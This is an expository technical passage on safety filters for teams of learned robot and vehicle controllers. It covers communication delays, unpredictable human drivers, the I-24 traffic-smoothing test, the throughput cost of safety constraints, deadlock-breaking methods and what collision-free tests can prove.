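Two cars drive towards each other in a narrow lane at 10 m/s each. A roadside computer measures the gap between them and sends it to both by radio. Each car can brake at 5 m/s², so each needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m to stop, and together they need 20 m.

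If the message is 0.2 s old, the gap has shrunk by 20 × 0.2 = 4 m since the measurement. For a reported gap of 22 m, the filter calculates a margin of 2 m, but the true gap is 18 m. Even if both cars brake fully at once, they collide at a closing speed of √(20² − 2 × 10 × 18) ≈ 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h. The error in the gap would be only 2 m if each car measured its own position and received only the other's by radio.

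A time stamp on the message allows the filter to subtract the 4 m, but the cars may also have changed speed since the measurement. If both accelerated at 4 m/s², the gap is only another 0.16 m shorter, but the closing speed is now 21.6 m/s and the cars need 23.3 m to stop. The filter therefore has to add about 3.5 m to its safety distance to cover the worst case, even with an exact time stamp.

Lost messages leave a car relying on older data about the others. At ten messages a second, with one in 20 lost independently, a receiver will miss three in a row about four times an hour. Real losses often come in bursts, for example when a truck blocks the signal, so long silences are more common than they would be if losses were independent. The cautious response is to assume that a silent car may do anything it physically can, and to brake while a safe stop is still certain.

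Teams whose members commit to plans that end with a stop can tolerate some lost messages, because the last plan that everyone checked remains safe. But an agent must keep following its old plan until its neighbours confirm that they received the new one. Otherwise, they may rely on a plan it has already abandoned.

A false message can do more damage than a late one. The error bound ε may be reasonable for a sensor, but a false message can give any position for a car or report one that doesn't exist. The receiver can compare messages with its own sensor readings and reject those that disagree by more than the sensor error. This check fails for cars that are out of sight, where radio is most useful.

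For unseen cars, a safe rule is to let messages add caution but never remove it. The receiver slows down if a message reports a car behind a building, but ignores a message that the road there is clear. An attacker could still hold up traffic with false reports, and the team would lose much of the speed expected from communication. Garg and colleagues list communication delays and errors among the open challenges in verifying learned controllers for robot teams.

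### Neighbours who do not brake

Many filters assume that both members of a pair will act to avoid a collision. In the earlier example, two drones 1 m farther apart than their minimum distance could approach at up to 1.41 m/s, provided that both braked fully. If only one brakes and the other flies straight on, they are still closing at 1 m/s when they reach the minimum distance. A drone that cannot rely on its neighbour to brake must therefore keep the closing speed to 1 m/s from the start, and may have to back away.

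The simulated cars at Neuweiler had the same weakness, because they relied on cars in the ring to slow down for them. A human driver who does not expect to have to slow down may react too late.

Robust barriers can allow for such drivers if w stands for the driver's behaviour instead of a measurement error. The condition then has to hold for every action in an assumed range. Suppose a car follows a human driver at a distance of d = 20 m and must stay at least 5 m behind. For simplicity, assume the car can change its speed instantly. With a decay rate of 0.5 per second, the barrier condition is

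v_car ≤ v_driver + 0.5 · (d − 5), for every speed v_driver in the assumed range.

If the driver ahead is certain to hold 15 m/s, the following car may drive at up to 22.5 m/s while it closes the gap. If the driver ahead might slow to 11 m/s before the next update, the limit is 18.5 m/s. If the driver ahead might stop completely, the limit is 7.5 m/s, half the speed of the car ahead, so the following car drops back until the gap is much larger.

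The designer has to choose the range, with the same trade-off as for the braking limit in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

### Merging among human drivers

A safety check can also use a single prediction of what the driver will do, instead of a range. *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues, 2021) does this for cars with learned driving policies that join or drive along a highway with human-driven cars. Every 0.2 seconds, each car's policy selects whether to change lanes left or right, speed up, slow down or hold speed. A "safety supervisor" checks these selections during training, and Chen and colleagues suggest running it on a roadside computer.

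To avoid searching all the joint actions, the supervisor checks the cars one at a time, starting with the most urgent. A car's priority is the sum of

- 0.5 if it is on the merge lane,
- the fraction of the merge lane it has already used, and
- −log(d / (1.2 · v)), where d is its distance to the car ahead in metres and v its speed in m/s.

The last term is positive when the car is less than 1.2 seconds behind the one ahead. A tiny random number breaks ties. For example, a car that has used 80% of the merge lane and is exactly 1.2 seconds behind the car ahead scores 0.5 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.3. A car on the highway at 25 m/s, 15 m behind another, scores 0.69 and goes after the merging car. If it were only 6 m behind, it would score 1.61 and go first.

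For each car in turn, the supervisor predicts the traffic several steps ahead. It assumes that cars already checked will carry out their approved actions and that the remaining learned cars will repeat their last ones. If the proposed action leads to a conflict, the supervisor replaces it with the action that keeps the largest minimum distance. That distance may still be too small, so the method reduces risk but cannot guarantee safety.

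To predict human drivers, the supervisor uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how people follow the car ahead:

acceleration = a · [ 1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)² ], with s* = s₀ + max{ 0, v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b)) }.

The driver's speed is v, the gap is s and the closing speed is Δv. The other symbols describe the driver: v₀ is the preferred speed, T the preferred time gap, s₀ the gap at a standstill, a the maximum acceleration and b a comfortable braking rate. The exponent is usually 4. A second model, MOBIL, predicts lane changes by assuming that drivers change lanes when the move is safe and would let them accelerate more.

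Suppose a car controlled by a learned policy merges 25 m ahead of a driver, and both are travelling at 25 m/s. With v₀ = 30 m/s, T = 1.5 s, s₀ = 2 m and a = 1.5 m/s², the formula predicts that the driver will brake at about 3 m/s². A driver looking at a phone does not brake, so after 1.6 seconds the driver's car is nearly 4 m further forward than if it had braked at that rate throughout.

A supervisor that predicts only a few steps ahead can be left without a safe action soon afterwards, but errors about human drivers build up over a longer prediction and make the supervisor too cautious. Chen and colleagues got the best results with eight or nine steps, or 1.6 to 1.8 seconds. A car at 25 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² needs more than four seconds to stop, so the prediction ends well before the car would stop. With eight steps, the check took about 28 ms in the densest traffic tested, well within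 the 200 ms between decisions.

Chen and colleagues report that the supervisor significantly reduced collisions during training. However, their simulator moved the human-driven cars with the same two driver models that the supervisor used to predict them, adding 5% random noise to acceleration and steering. The predictions were therefore nearly correct by design, and the tests included no distracted or aggressive drivers. The densest scenario had four to six cars controlled by learned policies and three to five human-driven ones.

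### Cars that do not move as predicted

Filters also need an accurate model of the team's own vehicles. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) names several properties that affect how a car responds to its controls: mass, air resistance, engine power, the engine's delay in responding to the throttle, and tyre grip.

Grip matters most for a filter based on a safe stop. On a wet road where the tyres allow braking at only 3.9 m/s², a car at 50 km/h needs almost 25 m to stop, instead of the 16 m it needs at 6 m/s². If the filter is still set for 6 m/s² and starts braking 16 m from an obstacle, the car hits it at about 29 km/h. Planning for 3.9 m/s² at all times would avoid this, but the car would keep unnecessarily long distances on dry roads.

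*Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse a learned policy performs when it is moved from a simulator to real vehicles. The lab has 20 model cars, each 22 cm long, and an overhead camera that locates them. "Zero-shot" means the policies ran on the cars without further training.

The researchers used MAPPO to train three policies on four simulated cars at an intersection, with penalties for collisions and for getting too close, but no safety filter. They then tested the policies with three cars on a larger map with a highway loop and ramps, in three settings. The first was the training simulator, in which cars respond instantly and positions are exact. The second was a "digital twin", a more realistic simulator with imperfect sensors and motors and a vehicle model fitted to recordings of the real cars. The third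 was the lab, with the real cars. They did 27 runs of 18 seconds in each setting.

| | Training simulator | Digital twin | Physical lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions between cars per 100 m | 0.37 | 2.10 | 4.49 |
| Distance outside the lane per 100 m | 46 m | 39 m | 41 m |
| Average speed | 0.76 m/s | 0.77 m/s | 0.73 m/s |

The collision rate in the lab was 12 times as high as in the training simulator. At these speeds, the three cars together covered about 1.1 km in each setting, so the rates mean roughly 4, 24 and 48 collisions. Measured in car lengths, 100 m for a model car is equivalent to 2 km for a full-size one.

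Physical imperfections do not account for all of the increase. In the training simulator, the policy controlled speed and steering directly. In the other two settings, its output became a planned path that a predictive controller followed. This controller smoothed the driving, and Beerwerth and colleagues say this is why the cars left their lanes less often than in the training simulator.

The twin and the lab used the same controller, so the increase from 2.10 to 4.49 is the better measure of the gap between simulation and reality. Beerwerth and colleagues attribute the gap to sensor noise, slow motors and communication delays. But the results varied so much between runs that chance could also explain the difference.

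The policies also drove poorly even in simulation, where they spent about 40% of the distance outside their lanes. In trials with five physical cars, collisions were so frequent that the researchers limited the benchmark to three cars. The benchmark did not include a filter in any setting, so it shows how much more a filter might have to correct on real cars, but not whether it would still prevent collisions. Model cars that drive below 2 m/s also differ from full-size cars in inertia and friction.

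Training can prepare policies for some of these differences. Engineers can adjust the simulator to match measurements of the real vehicles, or randomly vary properties such as mass, friction and delay so that the policy learns to handle a range of vehicles. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes two earlier tests of this idea on a scaled testbed. In a roundabout, a policy trained with random noise in its observations and actions had a 5% shorter travel time than one trained without noise. A later policy, trained against an adversary that chose the disturbances, did better than the one trained with random noise. Such training makes a policy less sensitive to errors, but it does not provide a bound that a filter could use in a proof.

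### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

The largest road test connected with this research took place near Nashville, Tennessee, from 14 to 18 November 2022. According to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*, it used 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues. It was meant to save fuel and ease congestion by smoothing out stop-and-go waves, in which one driver brakes and the drivers behind brake harder and harder in response.

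*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the team tested several controllers during the morning rush hour, some based on mathematical models and others on AI.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of learned controller. One set the car's acceleration, and the other worked through adaptive cruise control, the system that adjusts a car's speed to keep a gap to the car ahead. Neither steered. The cars had level 2 automation, which requires a human driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. Safety thus depended on the driver and, for the second kind, on cruise control, rather than on the learned policy alone.

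The cars also exchanged no messages with each other. A central server gave them target speeds based on traffic further ahead, using data that were about three minutes old and included only average speeds for stretches of 500 to 800 m. A car at 25 m/s travels 4.5 km in three minutes, so these data would be useless for avoiding a collision. They were good enough for advising cars when to slow down for a distant jam, because the cars did not need them to keep their distance from the vehicle ahead.

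The training was also for single agents. In the simulation described in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one learned car followed a lead car that repeated speeds recorded on Interstate 24, with 24 simulated human drivers behind. The learned car trained on 50-second sections of four recordings and had to reduce the energy use of the drivers behind it. These drivers were simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model, using settings that made traffic waves grow from car to car.

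Before the road test, Jang and colleagues simulated traffic in which 4% of the cars used the controller they had chosen for deployment. When a wave of braking passed through, fuel economy improved by 21% to 30%, depending on the version of the central speed planner. At a bottleneck, it improved by only 3%, but 15% more cars got through. In free-flowing traffic, fuel economy did not change.

On the road, researchers could use a permanent camera system to observe the effect on surrounding traffic. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of the highway and software that reconstructs each vehicle's path from the footage. The recordings are useful for studying traffic waves and fuel use, but they cannot show how safe the learned policies would have been on their own, because a human driver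 was ready to brake in every car.

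## What safety costs in speed, throughput and completed tasks

A collision rate means little without a measure of what the team got done, because a team of robots that never moves has no collisions. Some of the performance a team loses by staying safe is unavoidable, and the rest is due to the method that keeps it safe.

### The price of a limit

Let J(π) be the return of a joint policy π, for example the number of deliveries per hour in a warehouse. Let π* be the best policy without any safety limit, π*_d the best policy that stays within a limit d, and π the safe policy that the engineer actually obtains. Then

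J(π*) − J(π) = [ J(π*) − J(π*_d) ] + [ J(π*_d) − J(π) ].

A trained safe policy loses some throughput to the safety constraint itself, which no method can avoid, and some to conservatism and imperfect training, which a better method could recover. For example, if the best unconstrained policy makes 60 deliveries per hour, the best safe policy makes 54 and the trained policy makes 45, then the constraint accounts for 6 of the lost deliveries per hour and the method for the other 9.

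Safety constraints can't raise the best achievable performance, because an unrestricted policy can also drive safely. If adding a safety filter increases the number of deliveries, the policy without it was not the best one available.

For a limit on an average cost, such as collisions per hour, the multiplier λ at the optimum is the rate at which performance falls as the limit is tightened slightly. Kushwaha and colleagues call λ the "price" of the constraint. If λ is 200 deliveries per collision, lowering the limit from 0.02 to 0.01 collisions per hour reduces deliveries by about 2 per hour.

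Nobody knows the best safe policy for a large team, so experiments can show that a method was too cautious but not by how much in total. The layered method of Choi and colleagues cut the air taxis' travel times by a third, with no more near-collisions than training without a filter, so at least that much of the travel time was avoidable.

### Where the avoidable losses come from

Padded shapes are the most visible source of excess caution. A circle around one of the roundabout cars covers more than twice the car's area. Risk limits also become too cautious when engineers add up the risks of overlapping events as if they were separate. Independent masks rule out some safe joint actions.

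A robot that plans for the worst behaviour of every neighbour may find no safe way forward and freeze (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026, *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*).

Combining many safety conditions into one can also keep robots farther from a crossing than safety requires. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) considers warehouse robots in straight corridors that cross at one point. No two robots may both be within their stopping distance, plus a buffer, of the crossing. The controller combines the conditions for all pairs into one smooth function, which is never larger than the smallest of the pairs' safety margins. If ten robots are equally far from the crossing, the function is below that smallest margin by ln(45)/κ, where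 45 is the number of pairs and κ sets how sharp the approximation is. With κ = 10 per square metre, robots that could safely come within 1 m of the crossing have to stay 1.17 m away.

The stopping distance in the same controller may be calculated for weaker brakes than the robots have. The controller also adds a margin to cover a slack variable, which keeps the optimisation solvable by letting the robots violate the barrier condition by a bounded amount. Each allowance has a reason, but they add up, and the robots have to keep a distance that covers all of them.

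### Deadlock at a doorway

Suppose two round robots, each 20 cm wide, approach a 30 cm doorway side by side. They have the same speed, the same distance to go and the same policy and filter. Each robot observes the mirror image of what the other observes, so a deterministic policy gives them mirror-image actions, which keep their positions mirrored at every step. Neither can get ahead of the other, and they do not fit through together. If the filter works, they stop in front of the doorway and stay there.

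In a deadlock, every robot is safe but none makes progress. Rostomyan and colleagues define it as a state in which all speeds and commanded accelerations are zero and no robot has cleared the unsafe region. A robot that waits while another passes is therefore not in deadlock. In a livelock, the robots keep moving but make no progress, for example because two robots both back away from a doorway and then both return.

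Penalizing deadlock in the reward does not solve the doorway problem by itself, since the two robots would still choose mirror-image actions. During training, the policy samples its actions, and this randomness can break the tie. The deadlock may return if engineers remove the randomness for deployment.

### Three ways to break the tie

*LIVEPOINT* (Chen and Chandra, 2025) combines a barrier function with a rule for symmetric encounters. At every step, it calculates the angle between the line joining two robots and their relative velocity. If the angle is below 0.3 radians (about 17°), it treats the encounter as a likely deadlock and changes the robots' speeds, but not their paths, until one is at least twice as fast as the other.

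The factor of two comes from a short calculation. If both robots are a distance d from the point where their paths meet, the faster one has to travel d plus its own length l before the slower one has travelled d. The ratio of their speeds must therefore be at least

1 + l/d.

The required factor is 2 when the robots are one length away, but only 1.25 when they are four lengths away. A rule that always requires a factor of 2 slows a robot more than necessary if the robot detects the conflict early.

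Chen and Chandra simulated two small quadcopters at a doorway and at an intersection, with 50 runs of each.

| Method | Doorway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| LivePoint | 50 successes | 50 successes |
| LivePoint without the symmetry rule | 50 collisions | 50 collisions |
| Predictive control with a barrier function | 50 collisions | 50 deadlocks |

In the doorway test, the first robot reached its goal after 9.1 seconds and the second after 11.7. The second went through the doorway at less than a third of the first one's speed. No run tested a robot alone at the doorway, so these figures do not measure how much safety slowed the robots. The all-or-nothing results also suggest that the 50 runs were nearly identical, in which case they provide much less evidence than 50 independent tests would.

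Rostomyan and colleagues instead put a preference about who yields into the objective of a central controller. For two robots with accelerations u₁ and u₂, the added term is

(q₁₂ + q₂₁)·u₁u₂ + u_m·(q₁₂ − q₂₁)·(u₁ − u₂),

where u_m is the strongest braking, a negative number, and the designer chooses q₁₂ and q₂₁. Suppose both robots want to hold their speed, u_m is −1 m/s², q₁₂ is 0 and q₂₁ is 0.5. If the controller gives this term the same weight as staying close to the proposed accelerations, the best solution is for robot 1 to brake at 0.33 m/s² and robot 2 to speed up at 0.33 m/s². This happens before any safety condition takes effect, so a gap opens early. An ordinary safety filter changes nothing until its condition takes effect, however much weight it gives each robot. Rostomyan and colleagues derive conditions on the preferences and the robots' own controllers that rule out deadlock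 for any number of robots. The preferences do not fix the crossing order in advance.

Neuromorphic decision dynamics (NDD), the method of Sinhmar and colleagues, needs neither a central computer nor messages. Each robot keeps to its path and has an internal number z, which raises its speed when positive and lowers it when negative:

τ·ż = −ρ·z + tanh(u·h).

The term h is positive if the robot is due to reach the crossing first and negative if it is due later. Its size grows with the urgency of the conflict. The factor u sets how strongly the robot responds, ρ makes z decay and τ sets the pace. At an exact tie, h and z are both zero. If one robot is slightly ahead, it speeds up and the other slows down, which increases the lead and changes h further. When the conflict is urgent, this feedback outweighs the decay, so the tie is unstable.

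In a simplified version with two robots, h is k times the difference between their z values, and this difference grows exponentially at a rate of (2uk − ρ)/τ. With uk = 1, ρ = 1 and τ = 0.2 s, it doubles every 0.14 seconds and increases a hundredfold in less than a second.

In two trials, six real wheeled robots started around a circle and crossed to the opposite side. Each robot's starting position differed by at most 2.5 cm between the trials, yet the robot that crossed first in one trial crossed last in the other.

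Sinhmar and colleagues also ran 250 simulations with 4 to 32 car-like robots. All the robots reached their goals and stayed at least the required 0.7 m apart, but they took longer in larger teams. The guarantee applies only when every robot uses the method, and it excludes head-on encounters. Where two paths cross at an angle α, the robots must take turns using the stretch within 0.7/sin α metres of the crossing point. This distance grows from 0.7 m at a right angle to 4 m at 10°, and it is infinite when the robots meet head-on, so one robot then needs a new path. The simulations were favourable to the method because no paths crossed at less than 70°.

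### Varying the permitted risk

If researchers trained the same team under several risk limits and plotted return against measured risk, an engineer could see how much return the team would lose with each further reduction in risk. When the limit is on average risk, the best possible curve never dips below a straight line between two of its points, because the team can alternate between two policies at random. Suppose one policy makes 10 deliveries per run with 1 collision per 1,000 runs, and another makes 20 deliveries with 3. If the team tossed one shared coin before each run to choose between them, it would average 15 deliveries per run and 2 collisions per 1,000 runs. If a measured curve dips below such a line, the training failed to find a good policy at that limit.

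Studies of teams rarely provide enough points for such a curve. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025) compares two limits on a cost that counts collisions between agents, in a simulated task where each agent must reach its own goal. With a limit of 1, the agents took longer paths and were less likely to collide than with a limit of 6. This confirms the direction of the trade-off, but two points are too few to show where a stricter limit starts to reduce performance substantially.

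Other studies vary how cautious the method is rather than how much risk it permits. A larger safety margin made Def-MARL's agents safer but made them perform worse at the task, whereas the decay rate of the roundabout filter had little effect on traffic flow over most of its range. Below some level of caution, loosening the filter further apparently no longer helped the cars.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, vary both the limit and the caution, but only for single robots. Their algorithm, IP3O, adds a penalty to ordinary policy optimisation. Let x be the estimated cost minus the limit. The penalty is a fixed weight times

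x if x ≥ 0, and α·(exp(x/α) − 1) if x < 0.

The penalty grows with the excess above the limit and turns into a bonus below it, but the bonus can never exceed α. With α = 0.5, a policy that is 0.5 below the limit gets a bonus of 0.32, and one that is 2 below gets 0.49, so a policy gains little by becoming ever more cautious. The bonus still moves the policy somewhat below the limit, which Hazra and colleagues acknowledge can reduce the return.

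With α = 0.1, simulated running robots earned more reward but often exceeded the cost limit. With α = 0.5, they stayed within the limit and still earned a reasonable reward. Higher values did not make them much safer. In two navigation tasks, the algorithm also learned policies that met a range of cost limits.

Hazra and colleagues then tested a team version in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with ten cars at an intersection without signals and ten in a parking lot. Each car acted on its own simulated lidar readings, and training used the sum of all the cars' rewards. After 2,000 training episodes, the team's return was comparable to that of MAPPO and of MAP3O, which uses a penalty without the bonus.

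Accounting for safety did not clearly reduce return in these two scenes. Return partly reflected safety, because each evaluation episode ended at the first crash, which cut off the reward of all ten cars. But the comparison does not cover crash rates, so it does not show that the cars crashed less often than those trained with MAPPO.

### When safer robots finish more tasks

A crash usually ends a trip, so a filter that slows the robots down can still increase the number of trips they complete. Suppose a trip takes T seconds and fails with probability p. If a failed trip takes as long as a successful one, the team needs

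T / (1 − p)

seconds per completed trip. With T = 60 and p = 30%, this is 86 seconds, so a filter that prevents every crash is worthwhile even if it makes trips 25 seconds longer. With p = 1%, it is 60.6 seconds, and a filter that adds even one second reduces throughput.

A crash reduces throughput further if the wreck blocks the route. If every crash closes the route for ten minutes, a 1% chance of a crash per trip adds an average of 6 seconds to each trip, so the safety filter can add more than 6 seconds per trip before it reduces throughput. A simulator that removes crashed cars immediately leaves out this delay and makes unsafe driving look more productive than it is.

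The Backup-Horizon CBF increased the flow of cars when it corrected policies that collided often. In Kim, Zhang and colleagues' tests of different types of robots, however, slightly fewer robots arrived in time with the safe filter than with a barrier function that allowed violations.

### Comparing methods fairly

Collisions per kilometre or per completed trip are better measures than collisions per hour, which make a slow team look good. *CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, limits the expected total of a weighted sum for each car. The sum has one term that is 1 for a collision and another that depends on the time to collision with the nearest vehicles in front and behind. The same total could come from one crash or from a long period of close following, so a study that uses such a measure should also report the number of crashes.

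The papers also define "violation" differently. Chen and Chandra count contact between robots, while Sinhmar and colleagues count any approach closer than a required distance. Sinhmar and colleagues also count an arrival as a success only if the robot had no violation on the way.

Two filters with similar collision counts and throughput can feel very different to a passenger, as with model predictive shielding and the Backup-Horizon CBF in the roundabout. Studies should therefore also report how often a filter intervenes, how often it falls back on an emergency manoeuvre, and how abruptly the vehicles accelerate.

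Tuning can determine the result of a comparison, for example when a study runs the official MAPPO-Lagrangian code with its tiny step size. Researchers should give each method the same number of tuning runs, on maps they do not use for the final test.

LivePoint shows why methods should be tested with teams of different sizes. It succeeded in every two-robot test run by its developers, Chen and Chandra. In simulations by Sinhmar and colleagues with 4 to 32 robots, it was the best of the older methods, but its success rate stayed below 100% and fell as the team grew. Sinhmar and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving every method the same 50 starting arrangements for each team size, but like Chen and Chandra, they were comparing their own method with others.

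Small differences may also be due to chance. Suppose one method has two collisions in 50 runs and another has none in 50. If the two were equally safe, both collisions would still occur in the first method's runs about a quarter of the time.

### What a test without collisions proves

If collisions occur independently at a constant rate of r per kilometre, the probability of driving L kilometres without one is exp(−r·L). The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

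r = −ln(0.05) / L ≈ 3 / L.

No vehicle collided in the simulated rerun of the Neuweiler traffic. The recorded drivers covered 115 km, and zero collisions over that distance gives an upper bound of 0.026 collisions per kilometre, or one every 38 km. Ten times the distance without a collision would lower the bound only to one every 380 km.

Human drivers do far better than that. The fatal accident rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give for them works out at one per 50 million km, at an average speed of 50 km/h. Minor collisions are much more common than fatal ones, so the two rates are not directly comparable. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars have a fatal accident rate no higher than that of human drivers, testers would need to drive them 150 million km without a fatal accident.

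A simulator could cover that distance, but it would reproduce only the failures its programmers had modelled. The formula also assumes that test conditions resemble those in later use, so a clean record at one roundabout in Aachen is weak evidence of safety at an icy junction elsewhere.

Claims about very rare events therefore have to rest partly on proof. A proof by induction covers every state in the model, including those that would occur once in a billion kilometres of testing, but it guarantees nothing outside the model. The NDD proof, for example, requires everyone at the crossing to follow the same rule, so it does not cover a pedestrian who walks through.

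If a proof rules out collisions whenever its assumptions hold, the probability of a collision is at most the probability that an assumption fails. Engineers can often measure the probability of a failed assumption with much less testing than the probability of a collision. To show at 95% confidence that a car's brakes fall short of the assumed deceleration in no more than 0.1% of stops, they need about 3,000 test stops without a shortfall. If only one stop in 1,000 needs the full deceleration, and this need is independent of weak braking, then weak braking causes a problem in at most one stop in a million. The two are not independent on a wet road, because cars need to brake hard more often and their tyres provide less deceleration.
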